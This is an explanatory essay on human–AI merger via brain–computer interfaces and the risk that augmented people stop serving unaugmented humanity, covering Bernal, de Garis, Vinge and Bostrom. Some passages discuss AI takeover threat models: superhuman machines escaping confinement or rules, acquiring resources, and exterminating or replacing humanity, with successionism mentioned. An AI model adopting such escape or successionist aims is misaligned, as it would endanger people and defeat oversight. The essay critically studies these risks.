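# Human–AI merger and the risk that augmented humans stop siding with unaugmented humanity

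## What merger means and how the risk argument runs

Human–AI merger means joining an AI system to a person's mind so closely that the two think and act as one. The link could be a brain implant, an interface that needs no surgery, or a series of devices that take over brain functions one by one. Some writers forecast merger, and others recommend it. Its advocates include Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who back the interface companies Neuralink and Merge Labs and present merger as a way for people to keep up with AI that matches or exceeds them across most mental tasks. Others worry that merged people might be far more capable than unaugmented people and might no longer side with them.

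An augmented human is a person whose mind is joined to technology that raises their mental abilities well beyond the human range. An unaugmented human lacks such technology, either by choice or because they have no access to it. AI researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean the fit between a machine's aims and human ones, but it can also describe the fit between groups of people. Augmented people are aligned with unaugmented humanity as long as their aims and actions still give real weight to unaugmented people's interests.

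### What supporters hope for

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, or that they ought to do so. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Enhancement*, traces the modern idea to late twentieth-century thinkers such as Julian Huxley, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. They hoped that drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants would overcome limitations such as disease, death, weakness of will, and a mind that can handle only a few variables at a time. Danaher answers the complaint that only the rich would benefit by arguing that it is usually better to give everyone the advantage. He is most persuaded by the practical objection that, after fifty years of excitement, most studies of drugs, stimulators and similar technologies find modest and often ambiguous effects.

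AI adds a defensive motive for augmentation. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) attribute to Musk and others the argument that if AI keeps improving, people will become obsolete unless they augment themselves radically. Erler and Müller expect the case for fusion with AI to grow stronger as AI surpasses people in one field after another, but say nobody has explained in much detail how fusion would work.

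### Degrees of merger

Daily use of an external AI is the loosest tie between a person and an AI, and most people would call it tool use. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which gets the multiplication right without making anyone better at arithmetic. Such use falls under intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intelligence with tools, interfaces or biology rather than building a separate thinking machine. But on the extended mind thesis, which Erler and Müller take from the philosopher Andy Clark and call controversial, an outside resource becomes part of a person's mind if it is reliably available, its information is easy to access when needed, and the person accepts that information more or less automatically. An AI adviser that someone consults all day and never doubts might already qualify. Automatic acceptance matters to the risk argument whether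 or not the thesis is right, because a person who takes advice without checking it is easy to steer.

A closer tie needs a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or both. Reading is possible because nerve cells fire small electrical pulses in patterns that differ from one intended movement to another, even when illness or injury keeps the command from reaching the muscles. Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon who implanted a Paradromics speech device, explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice* that when a patient tries to produce a "p" but cannot, electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands the muscles, pick up the attempt. Electrodes worn on the scalp can also record brain activity, but in less detail.

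*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole chain from brain signals to words in one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the speech area of his motor cortex. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the recorded neural firing to estimate the probability of each English speech sound. A language model then finds the most likely word sequence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own can read them aloud. The software keeps recalibrating itself in the background because the signals drift over the months.

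He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Of about 183,000 sentences, 53 percent came out exactly right and another 26 percent mostly right, and he corrected 13 percent by hand. These results are impressive, but the decoder works on attempted speech, which is narrower than "mind reading" suggests. The Paradromics volunteer has produced a sentence by imagining the words without moving her lips, but Willsey says that even then the device picks up processing in the motor cortex just before the command goes out to the muscles. Neither device extracts a belief or a plan that the person has not begun to put into words.

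Adding electrodes to brain implants would help, though perhaps less than expected. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports on two decades of trials by the BrainGate network, with 14 people and 20 implants, some of which still picked up signals after seven years. Decoding quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 electrodes to 200 would bring about the same gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The tests used simple cursor tasks, and the pattern may not hold for richer signals, but it is a reason to doubt that adding electrodes alone will widen the channel to the brain.

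A BCI can also write to the brain by sending electrical pulses into the tissue. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, describes a two-way system built by Flesher and colleagues, in which paralysed people steered a robotic arm through electrodes in their motor cortex while stimulation gave them artificial touch. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three paralysed men adjusted the pulses themselves until they felt right for various virtual objects, and could later match sensation to object well above chance without seeing anything. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a follow-up of five people over two to ten years. Stimulation still produced a sense of touch in the person with the longest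 record, although the current needed to feel anything had gradually risen over the years.

Doctors have used brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease for much longer. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* explains that the standard device delivers the same pulses whatever the patient's state, while newer ones sense a brain rhythm that accompanies the symptoms and adjust the stimulation to it. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, the US regulator has approved one such self-adjusting system, Medtronic's BrainSense, for movement disorders. So a device that reads the brain and stimulates it in response, without the patient's approval each time, is already a commercial product. The stimulation is very crude, however. It can ease a tremor, and experimental implants can produce a feeling of touch on the hand, but none of these systems puts a thought into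 the patient's mind.

Gradual replacement is the furthest degree of merger. Devices would take over the work of brain tissue piece by piece until much of the person's thinking ran on hardware. Barfield and Williams (2017), in *Cyborgs and Enhancement Technology*, mention an artificial hippocampus, a substitute for a brain structure needed to form memories, but replacement on the scale that merger would require remains a thought experiment. They also report a scale by the engineer Kevin Warwick, which separates brain-linked devices for therapy from those for going beyond normal abilities, and they remark that turning one into the other may take only a software rewrite. That seems right about some of the hardware but less obviously right about the abilities, since no one has yet written the software that would make a healthy person cleverer.

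As of December 2026, no implant connects a strong AI to a brain. The closest is a Neuralink prototype from October. According to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación*, the user imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and a task, and the words go to an agent that does the task on a computer. The agent runs on Grok, the AI model from Musk's business group. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that one participant has tried it and that the company has released no detailed figures on speed, accuracy or reliability. Grok receives the request much as it would from a keyboard, and Neuralink describes no signal from Grok back into the brain.

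Even a one-way link can make it unclear who wrote a message. Brad Smith, a Neuralink user, has let Grok help draft his replies to people online. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports a concern that readers can no longer tell what he meant to say from what the model suggested.

### The argument in four steps

The risk argument starts from a future in which the closer degrees of merger work, and work well. It then runs as follows:

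1. Merger gives some people much greater power than others.
2. It changes whom they identify with or what they value, or in some other way turns their actions against the interests of unaugmented people.
3. Unaugmented people lose the means to check them.
4. Marginalisation or domination follows.

Identifying with a group means counting oneself a member and treating its interests as one's own. Marginalisation is a loss of income, influence or standing, whether or not anyone intends harm. Domination is being subject to another's power with no way to check it.

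All the steps together are less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should put the whole argument at about 24 percent. But domination, as just defined, does not require the second step. If augmented people hold great power and nobody can check it, everyone else is already dominated, however kind the powerful are. The second step determines how augmented people use that power. Proof that they remain fond of humanity would therefore weaken the argument without refuting it.

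### Four ways to lose alignment

The second step is the most distinctive part of the argument and also the vaguest, because at least four different things could cause it.

**Values change.** Ana, a hospital manager, used to fight for the dementia ward. Two years after her merger, she finds slow, forgetful people uninteresting and believes they have a lower moral status (the weight a being's interests carry, and the protection others owe it, for its own sake), so she closes the ward without guilt. An extreme version of this change would be conversion to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

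**Group identification changes.** Tomasz believes in fairness and loyalty as much as he did before. But he spends his days linked to eighty other augmented people, and when he says "we" he now means them. On the city council he votes to spend the school money on a training centre that only they can use, and he thinks of this as looking after his own people.

**Interests diverge while values stay the same.** Priya has kept her old friends and principles, but her income now depends on computing power that uses a great deal of electricity. When the town proposes limiting that use to lower household bills, she campaigns against it. She is no more selfish than she was, but she now has a financial reason to oppose the limit.

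**Someone else steers the augmented person.** Daniel sits on a procurement board. The company that made his implant releases an update that makes arguments in its favour come to mind slightly sooner and feel slightly more convincing. He awards the company the contract and is sure that the judgement was his own.

Daniel's case is the best grounded in existing technology and business practice. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards its own interests, and that hackers could seize the signals a two-way BCI sends into the brain. Daniel, unlike Ana, is also a victim. The cases therefore need different remedies. Security rules and liability law might protect Daniel but would not change Tomasz's loyalties, and a tax might deal with Priya's conflict of interest but would not change Ana's contempt.

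### What would count as evidence

The first step depends on comparing a person with an implant to a person who uses the same AI by keyboard or voice. If both have strong AI, merger adds only the difference between them. Today's results do not show an advantage for the implant. In the BrainGate data, three of the 14 arrays tested for movement reached more than 70 percent accuracy compared with ordinary mouse control by people without disabilities. Erler and Müller accept controlling a machine by thought as a new capacity, and so an enhancement of sorts, but it gives no advantage over someone whose hands work. Sellers' claims deserve particular suspicion. Erler and Müller point out, for example, that people wearing headbands that monitor attention may concentrate better merely because they know someone is watching.

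To show that an implant changed people's values or loyalties, researchers would have to study the same people before and after implantation, alongside similar patients without implants, because grave illness and the recovery of lost speech can each alter a person's outlook. Choices that involve a sacrifice, such as whom someone gives money to, would be better evidence than stated feelings. A patient's remark that the device feels like part of the body is weak evidence because it doesn't show whom the patient sides with. Barfield and Williams suggest that an enhanced person's desires, intentions and character may come to reflect a new "cyborg identity", a conjecture they draw from John Locke's account of the self as a matter of psychological continuity. Signs of diverging interests would appear in holdings, contracts and votes, while signs of steering would appear in device logs, security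 tests and the terms on which companies supply updates.

The third step is about institutions. High prices are relevant (Paradromics' early planning figure is $150,000 to $250,000 per device), but a costly implant does not by itself take away anyone's vote or right to sue. Stronger evidence would be checks that had stopped working, such as regulators who could no longer follow the decisions they oversee, or strikes that no longer cost an employer anything. Unaugmented people with good AI of their own might keep such checks working for a long time.

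The signs of the last step would be a falling share of income, public office or legal protection among unaugmented people. It would be hard to trace that decline to merger, because AI that isn't joined to anyone's brain could also push wages down. There is also no population of augmented people to observe yet. Xing and colleagues cite one count of 67 people with long-term implants in clinical trials between 1998 and 2023, and a looser count of 214 patients, but the field aims to restore communication and control to people with severe motor impairment. Until there is such a population, the case for the last step has to rest on comparison with older inequalities of power, which can show that such an outcome is possible but give much less evidence of how likely it is.

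## Two forecasts of a divided humanity: Bernal in 1929 and de Garis in 2005

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal asked why inequality had never split the human species. One class or culture had repeatedly risen so far above the rest that the gap looked permanent, he wrote, but each time that group fell or its advantages spread to everyone. He thought this happened because aristocrats differed only superficially from other people and were not changing themselves in ways that kept widening the gap. Scientists might one day escape both limits by rebuilding their own bodies, and Bernal gave this future, or something like it, about an even chance.

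### Bernal's "effective bar"

Bernal wrote before electronic computers existed, so his transformed people merge with instruments, and later with one another, rather than with AI. He imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on artificial circulation and attach its nerves to electrical apparatus. In time the operation becomes a normal stage of life. A person spends 60 to 120 years in the flesh, free for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then emerges from surgery and retraining as a brain in a short, rigid cylinder. The brain sees through telescopes and microscopes, detects radio waves and X-rays with new sense organs, and works distant machinery by will alone.

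Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can be joined to a machine, it can also be joined to another person's brain. He expected such links to become more or less permanent, until several minds worked as one organism with its own ranks and division of labour. Each member would feel part of the whole more strongly than the most fanatical member of a religious sect. Eventually, synthetic parts would replace brain cells too.

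Bernal wrote that once people began to change themselves in this way, there would be "an effective bar" between altered and unaltered humanity. He put scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps 10 percent of the world's population, on the altered side. He thought leaving the other 90 percent as they were would cause less trouble than trying to change everybody. Given peace, plenty and freedom, most people might be content to let the fanatics alter themselves. If they later realised that something terrifying had happened, they would be too late to stop it.

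They would also have lost most of their power by then. Bernal expected scientific bodies to gain real authority while remaining advisory in name, because advances in psychology would make advice more effective and force less necessary. The same advances would let rulers keep the masses docile but seemingly in perfect freedom. Transformed men would soon control even the surgeons who carried out the transformation. Of the four steps in the risk argument, Bernal worked out the loss of checks in most detail.

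### What holds the species together

Bernal saw two obstacles to a split. One was scientists' practical dependence on everyone else. Laboratories were coming to resemble factories and needed more and more routine workers. Research also needed first-class minds, and because nobody could identify a future genius at birth, the only way to find them all was to educate the whole population.

The other obstacle was scientists' feeling that they belonged to humanity. Bernal thought no one would be more shocked than they at the suggestion that they were founding a new species and abandoning the rest. He called unconscious identification with the group a terrific force, and believed the species could not divide as long as individual scientists had it. Recruiting scientists from ever wider circles strengthened the feeling.

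Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. As science became more important, scientists would control their own large funds, and their corporations might become almost independent states. These would run huge experiments that outsiders were less and less able to judge. In a future Soviet state, scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Scientists would then naturally identify with the progress of science rather than with a class, a nation or "a humanity outside science". Everyone else would be less likely to resist, having been taught to put scientific values above moral and political ones.

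Money, power and a shared purpose can cause this change of loyalty without surgery, as they might in any profession that came to govern itself. The new bodies make the division permanent, because an ordinary elite's children may rejoin everyone else by marrying out, failing their exams or losing the family fortune, while a brain in a cylinder stays separate. The change resembles the one in the previous section, where Tomasz keeps his principles but means a smaller group when he says "we".

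Bernal also gave reasons why surgery might change people's values directly. He argued that the mind evolved together with the body, so altering the body would alter the mind in unpredictable ways, and he expected people to go ahead anyway. He thought mechanised people would probably control their own feelings and call up whichever mood suited the task. They could presumably also switch off pity or guilt that got in the way, though Bernal did not discuss this.

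These forecasts are weak evidence about how likely a split is. The even chance is not based on any calculation, and Bernal's expectation that capitalism would not let scientific corporations grow so rich and powerful looks wrong now that private companies such as Neuralink lead the development of brain implants. His account of the practical obstacle holds up better. Strong AI could do the routine work and much of the thinking, and an augmented elite would then need other people far less than Bernal's scientists did.

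However, he may have overrated the emotional obstacle. He gives the example of scientists who feel they are serving humanity whether they are inventing submarines or the depth charges that sink them. People can evidently identify with humanity and still build weapons to kill some of its members.

### Extinction or a zoo

Bernal described two possible endings. In the first, the world has no room for both types, and the better-organised beings must reduce the others' numbers "in self-defense" until the others no longer seriously inconvenience them. In the second, the transformed people move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity. The planet becomes a "human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants do not know they are there for observation and experiment.

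The appeal to self-defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of his story, in which the unaltered majority is docile and could not stop the transformation. If its members posed a threat, they would have kept some power to resist. "Inconvenience" suggests the simpler motive that they take up room and resources, a conflict of interest that could arise without any hatred.

The zoo is the more instructive ending because it involves no cruelty that the inhabitants could notice. They live well and feel free, but their keepers dominate them completely, since they have no say over what is done to them and no way to learn that they have keepers. Bernal thought the prospect ought to please both scientists, who would have their research, and humanists, who would have a good life on Earth. But he admitted that people do not really want the future to be so predictable, and he left open whether they would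 turn away from this prospect.

Bernal himself raised the most damaging objection to his forecast, that people might get all the control they need from responsive machines outside an unaltered body. He conceded that the first transformed men might perform worse than healthy ones, though they would be better off than dead ones. But he answered that natural limits would sooner or later hold unaltered people back and the mechanised would pull ahead. However, the brain in the cylinder is the same brain it was before, and someone with working hands could use the same telescopes and machines. Today's implants do not outperform an ordinary computer mouse, so they give no reason to expect the mechanised to pull ahead. Linking brains together or replacing their cells might produce a real mental advantage, so the effective bar depends on the most speculative part of the book. Bernal also accepted that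 the psychological effects of the surgery might "wreck the whole organism".

### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent years designing hardware to evolve "artificial brains", expects the unaltered majority to be terrified, whereas Bernal expected it to be too comfortable to resist. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis predicted that the politics of the twenty-first century would center on which species was to dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on the question. He developed the idea into a forecast of war in a book published in 2005. A 2001 draft of that book, titled *The Artilect War*, gives the argument at length, and a 2008 paper of the same title condenses it.

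An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. De Garis expects the question of whether to build artilects to divide humanity into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build them. They see this as the next step in evolution and almost as a religion, and they accept the risk that artilects will wipe out humanity. Many of them are close to successionism, which still has supporters today.
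- **Terrans** want to prevent it, because they fear extermination.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial components to their own brains.

De Garis writes much less about the Cyborgs than about the other two camps. In the draft he mostly treats them as a branch of the Cosmists, and when readers complained that he had neglected them, he replied that he wanted to keep his scenario simple. He describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and admits that he chose the camps' names to favour the Cosmists.

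### Why the Terrans treat Cyborgs as machines

De Garis bases the Terrans' view of Cyborgs on a calculation of processing speed. A human brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> connections between nerve cells, each handling about 10 bits a second, so it processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. A few cubic centimetres of artificial brain, storing one bit on each atom, would hold nearly 10<sup>24</sup> bits. If each bit could switch 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the implant would process about 10<sup>39</sup> bits a second, and the original brain would contribute roughly one part in 10<sup>23</sup> of the total. The brain's share would still be negligible if the implant were only a cubic millimetre, the size of a grain of sugar.

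De Garis concludes that a Terran would see such a person as an "artilect in human disguise". He imagines a mother who has a grain of this material put into her newborn's brain. The child looks the same but uses almost none of its mental capacity for human thoughts, and in his view the mother has in effect killed her baby. Terrans would also suspect everybody, because they could not easily tell who had been altered.

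De Garis's arithmetic supports less than he concludes from it, because it compares switching rates, which don't measure intelligence, let alone loyalty. He notes in the 2008 paper that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain and still far from intelligent. A calculator that does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic doesn't decide what the accountant cares about. Whether an implant would decide what its user cares about depends on which part of the combined system sets the goals, which can't be determined from bits per second. This is part of Vernor Vinge's question of whether an amplified human is safer than a machine.

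De Garis concedes that during a transition, when artilects are still small, the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally, and it would then make sense to distinguish Cyborgs from artilects. Any augmented people who appear in the near future would belong to that transition. By de Garis's own account, Terrans would be wrong to lump them with the machines, though a frightened public might do so anyway.

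### How Cyborgs bring the war closer

Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the conflict by having everyone become an artilect step by step, which would leave no separate human species for artilects to threaten. De Garis calls this naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. Rich countries could afford the technology sooner than poor ones, and he expects millions of people to refuse it. Elsewhere in the draft, however, he finds it "harder to judge" whether everybody might eventually be won over, and expects millions if not billions of people to try becoming Cyborgs as they see their friends benefit.

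A partial transition is worse than none because of timing. De Garis argues that Terrans can win only before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist. As Cyborgs become more common in daily life, Terrans see that they are running out of time, grow more alarmed and strike sooner. Cyborgs who upgrade themselves in the hope of making conflict unnecessary therefore give Terrans a reason to start it.

The danger here comes from unaugmented people's fear. A Cyborg could be entirely loyal to the rest of humanity and still be attacked, because Terrans cannot observe that loyalty and cannot risk being wrong about it. De Garis adds that rejection would push Cyborgs towards the Cosmists, the only people likely to accept them. Persecution could therefore cause the change of allegiance that the persecutors feared. The four-step argument does not include this feedback loop.

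### Does a first strike make sense?

De Garis's Terrans would rather kill a few million people than risk the lives of billions. To test that reasoning by expected deaths, let *p* be the chance that artilects or Cyborgs exterminate humanity if nobody strikes, and *c* the share of humanity that dies as a result of the strike. If the strike removes the danger completely, it saves lives on average whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

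If the strike kills eight million of the eight billion people alive, or 0.1 percent of humanity, it looks worthwhile once the chance of extermination exceeds 0.1 percent. The argument is dangerous because few people could say with confidence that the risk is lower than that.

But de Garis does not expect the plan to work. He expects the Cosmists to read what the Terrans write, arm themselves and strike back. If the Terrans' strike starts a war that kills a quarter of humanity, it saves lives on average only if the chance of extermination without it exceeds 25 percent. If the chance of such a war is one in ten, and the strike otherwise goes as planned, the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.6 percent.

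The Terrans might also lose. De Garis gives them at least even odds against the Cosmists. If the odds are exactly even and a quarter of humanity dies whoever wins, the surviving three quarters still face the original danger half the time, so the expected loss from fighting is 0.25 + 0.375*p*. That is smaller than *p* only if *p* is above 40 percent. De Garis also thinks that the war may recur several times "until eventually the Cosmists win". In that case, fighting kills billions of people and only delays the danger, so no value of *p* makes it worthwhile unless the delay itself is very valuable.

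De Garis's forecast undercuts the case for the strike that is supposed to bring it about. He writes that the chance of artilects deciding to exterminate humanity may be remote. Terrans who believed that, and also that a strike would lead to billions of deaths, would have a strong reason not to strike.

The best argument the Terrans could make in reply is that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also rules out all future generations. De Garis relies on a related idea when he says humanity is more likely to survive a war among humans than a decision by artilects to exterminate it. If extinction counted as ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the 25 percent threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. But the war de Garis describes, with nuclear weapons and engineered plagues that destroy human brains, could also cause extinction, and the extra weight would then count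 against fighting as well.

Most of de Garis's Terrans refuse to calculate and insist on zero risk. That rule is no help when every course of action carries some risk of extinction. It also leaves out choices other than striking and doing nothing. De Garis's own scenario includes a worldwide ban on machines above a safe level of intelligence, and augmented people could accept limits on the power of their implants and let others inspect them. An expected-deaths calculation, whatever its result, leaves out the wrong of killing people for what they might become.

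### De Garis's evidence

Three kinds of evidence support the forecast, none of them strong. The hardware argument extends Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every year or two. De Garis expected this trend to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, so that a handheld object could store a trillion trillion bits, but no such object exists. He also expected engineers to build artilects by copying the brain and evolving circuits through random mutation and selection, but the language models that have since brought AI to the general public came from training neural networks on text. Despite this change of method, his point that nobody can fully predict how such complex systems will behave has held up better than his timetable.

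To predict the number of deaths, he draws a curve through the major wars since 1800. He gives one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The fourth point, at "billions", is the artilect war itself, so the trend rests on three observations. Extending it does produce billions of deaths. If the Second World War killed 75 million, deaths grew 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, and the same rate of growth would give nearly eight billion by 2085. But the result depends heavily on which wars he includes. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 million people, and including it would interrupt the steady rise. De Garis's total for political deaths in the twentieth century also varies, from about 200 million in the draft to about 300 million in the 2008 paper. Above all, a curve of this kind shows at most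 how deadly a great war would be if one broke out, not whether people will fight over AI.

His evidence that they will comes from votes at his own talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though the artilects might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 percent did. He infers that the even split will make the conflict more bitter.

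People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and these people had just heard the case from a speaker who calls building artilects his religion. They voted on a yes-or-no question that did not mention Cyborgs, and de Garis says most of them, like him, were highly ambivalent. Raising a hand also does not show that a person would kill over the question. De Garis does not seem to rely on the votes when he discusses the general public, since his "gut feeling" is that most people will side with the Terrans once the choice becomes serious.

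### Criticism and replies

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an admiring profile, *Hugo de Garis*, on his website, but he finds de Garis's political forecasts much less convincing than his scientific work. Goertzel doubts that there will be another world war and expects that any such war would be caused by religion, money and national pride. Still, he calls the dilemma real and thinks arguments over AI will get mixed up with these older conflicts. That seems more plausible than a purely ideological war. Governments that already distrusted each other might each see the other's augmented soldiers as a threat, even if nobody called themselves a Cosmist or a Terran.

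Other critics have been blunter. The AI researcher Chris Malcolm called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and the engineer Kevin Warwick called it a "hellish nightmare" of the kind seen in films, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on him. These remarks offer no arguments, and de Garis's readers raised better objections.

One reader pointed out that humans evolved past apes without feeling any urge to exterminate them. De Garis replies that trust is not enough when the survival of the species is at stake, and that people slaughter cows and pigs without a second thought. Another reader expected artilects to be absorbed gradually into human life until "they become us and we become them". De Garis replies that most mothers would be repelled by the idea of modifying their babies, and that he foresees only distrust, hatred and,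 in the longer term, war. His point about trust is fair, but it shows only that some people would be afraid, not that they would organise a global massacre rather than vote for a ban.

De Garis also faced a charge of hypocrisy, because he was building artificial brains while warning that such work could lead to billions of deaths and helping to set up a film company to dramatise the danger. He admits to being torn, and says the public needs time to decide before the technology arrives. He concedes that raising the alarm might hasten the war, but answers that the war is not certain and that humanity would be more likely to survive it than an attack by artilects. The first answer is weak because he expects fear to cause the fighting. The second assumes that the war would prevent the attack, although he expects the Cosmists to win in the end.

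De Garis has not withdrawn the forecast. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the introduction to an interview with him, describes the Terrans refusing to be "cyborged" and going to war with both Cosmists and would-be artilects. Index's *Az emberiség túlélése a tét* (2023) reports that he repeated the warning after ChatGPT appeared, arguing that most people will not tolerate being the second species. He also said that AI would overtake human intelligence within the foreseeable future.

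That shorter timetable creates a problem for the forecast. In the 2001 draft, de Garis doubted that machines would match people within 50 years, and he made the war depend on slow progress. The Terrans need time to notice the danger, form parties and arm themselves. He wrote that if less than about five years pass between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth, there will probably be no war between Cosmists and Terrans, because events will have moved too fast for either side.

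## Vinge's question: whether an amplified human is safer than a machine

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from people working so closely with computers and networks that the combination was superhuman, or from biological improvements to the brain. Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route than AI, but later in the essay he gave reasons to doubt this.

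### A route that starts from people

Vinge doubted that anyone could control a superhuman machine. He compared confining one to imprisoning a person whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend the equivalent of ten years planning an escape while about five minutes passed for the jailers. He thought strict built-in rules would eventually fail too, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would build unrestricted ones. If neither confinement nor rules work, safety depends heavily on what the new mind wants.

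Amplification also looked easier to Vinge, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, whereas AI researchers have to work out what a mind is before they can build one. Many of the projects he recommended were modest, such as human–computer teams at chess tournaments, or networks that let a group pool its members' expertise without their egos getting in the way.

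Vinge thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He wrote that much of this deadliness may no longer be necessary, since losers in the modern world can copy the winners' tricks or join their enterprises, but the instinct remains. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much gentler than one "based on fang and talon".

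That comparison leaves out the affection for children, loyalty to friends and distress at others' pain that evolution also gave people, and that a mind built from nothing would lack too. Nor does a machine need evolved instincts to become a rival. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide variety of goals would give an AI a reason to acquire resources, even if the goals had nothing to do with people. AI companies also no longer build from nothing in Vinge's sense. They train language models on human writing, which contains plenty of both rivalry and kindness.

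### Looking back at one's former self

In the best future Vinge could imagine, people would become their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. They would treat the unaltered "stay-behinds" kindly, and might even let them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. But the stay-behinds would still depend on the goodwill of others as much as the people in Bernal's zoo do.

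Vinge saw a problem even in this benign future. A mind would have to grow to live for ever, because otherwise it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. It would eventually be everything the original person was, but vastly more, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with that person when it looked back.

A mind that felt nothing for its past self might also feel nothing for living people who resembled that self, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Hardly any adults remember being two years old, yet most are fond of two-year-olds, partly because evolution made them so. That is a reason to start from a human being, provided that the fondness survives as the mind grows. Remembering one's origins is not enough to ensure sympathy, since someone who has escaped poverty may feel either solidarity with poor people or contempt for them.

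Vinge also expected superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He suggested that a future ethics might include rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection, the rate at which it carries information. If amplified people drew the line that way, they would count those linked to them as part of themselves, and people without implants, who could only talk to them, would be outsiders. Tomasz, the councillor linked to eighty other augmented people, would then think he was looking after himself, rather than favouring a group, when he voted for their training centre.

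### Gannis's fear

In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) still found amplification attractive, partly because it might let researchers keep up with events and let very large numbers of thoughtful people advise on them. But he also paraphrased the fears of his friend Mike Gannis, who thought people carried millions of years of "bloody baggage" in the back of their brains, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. According to Vinge, Gannis indicated that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

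Vinge accepted everything except the last sentence. Still, the joke is a fair description of the problem, because most people would nominate themselves and few would have good reason to accept anyone else's nomination.

He offered two remedies. Governments and universities should encourage public research on amplification, because nobody can ban secret military research on it. As many people as possible should also benefit from amplification, because humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

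Both remedies are meant to keep any one group from getting far ahead, so they address the loss of checks but not the baggage or the change of loyalty. People running secret programmes can also use public research while publishing nothing in return. Both remedies also need time. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. In a hard takeoff, hardly anyone outside the original laboratory would have time to gain access to the technology.

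### Augmentation as a source of safe motives

The case for starting with a human is that a superintelligence needs motives, and writing them down is extremely hard. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses several ways of supplying them. Designers could state the values or rules directly, limit the machine's goals to a narrow task, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection. They could also avoid having to write the motives down by using "augmentation", which means making a system that already has acceptable motives more intelligent.

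Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, points out that a person is the obvious candidate for amplification. He describes a robot that must never let a human come to harm and therefore puts everybody into an artificial coma. A decent person knows without being told that nobody meant this.

Augmentation is possible only on some routes to superintelligence. It could apply to implants, biological enhancement, organisations, or brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a scanned brain on a computer). It does not apply to a new AI that has no motives yet. If such an AI becomes superintelligent first, augmentation will not be an option.

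Bostrom was also unsure that human motives would survive the process. They are complicated and poorly understood, and nobody could guarantee how they would work in a vastly more powerful mind. Linking people into a collective might worsen their attitude to outsiders. He thought an AI with a clean mathematical design might be easier to check than an enhanced person, even though the AI would be stranger.

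That advantage has not appeared, because developers train today's AI systems rather than specify them, and only partly understand the result. Developers can at least test thousands of copies of a system before anyone relies on it. No one can do that with a person, although we may learn more about someone's character from decades of ordinary life among other people than from a test.

Danaher describes two ways augmentation could fail. It could start with the wrong person. A superintelligent Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but a superintelligent Hitler might be a nightmare, and a series of upgrades could exaggerate much smaller flaws. The process could also corrupt a good person. A super-rational human might become an antinatalist, believing it wrong to bring anyone into existence, and decide that annihilating humanity would be the best outcome.

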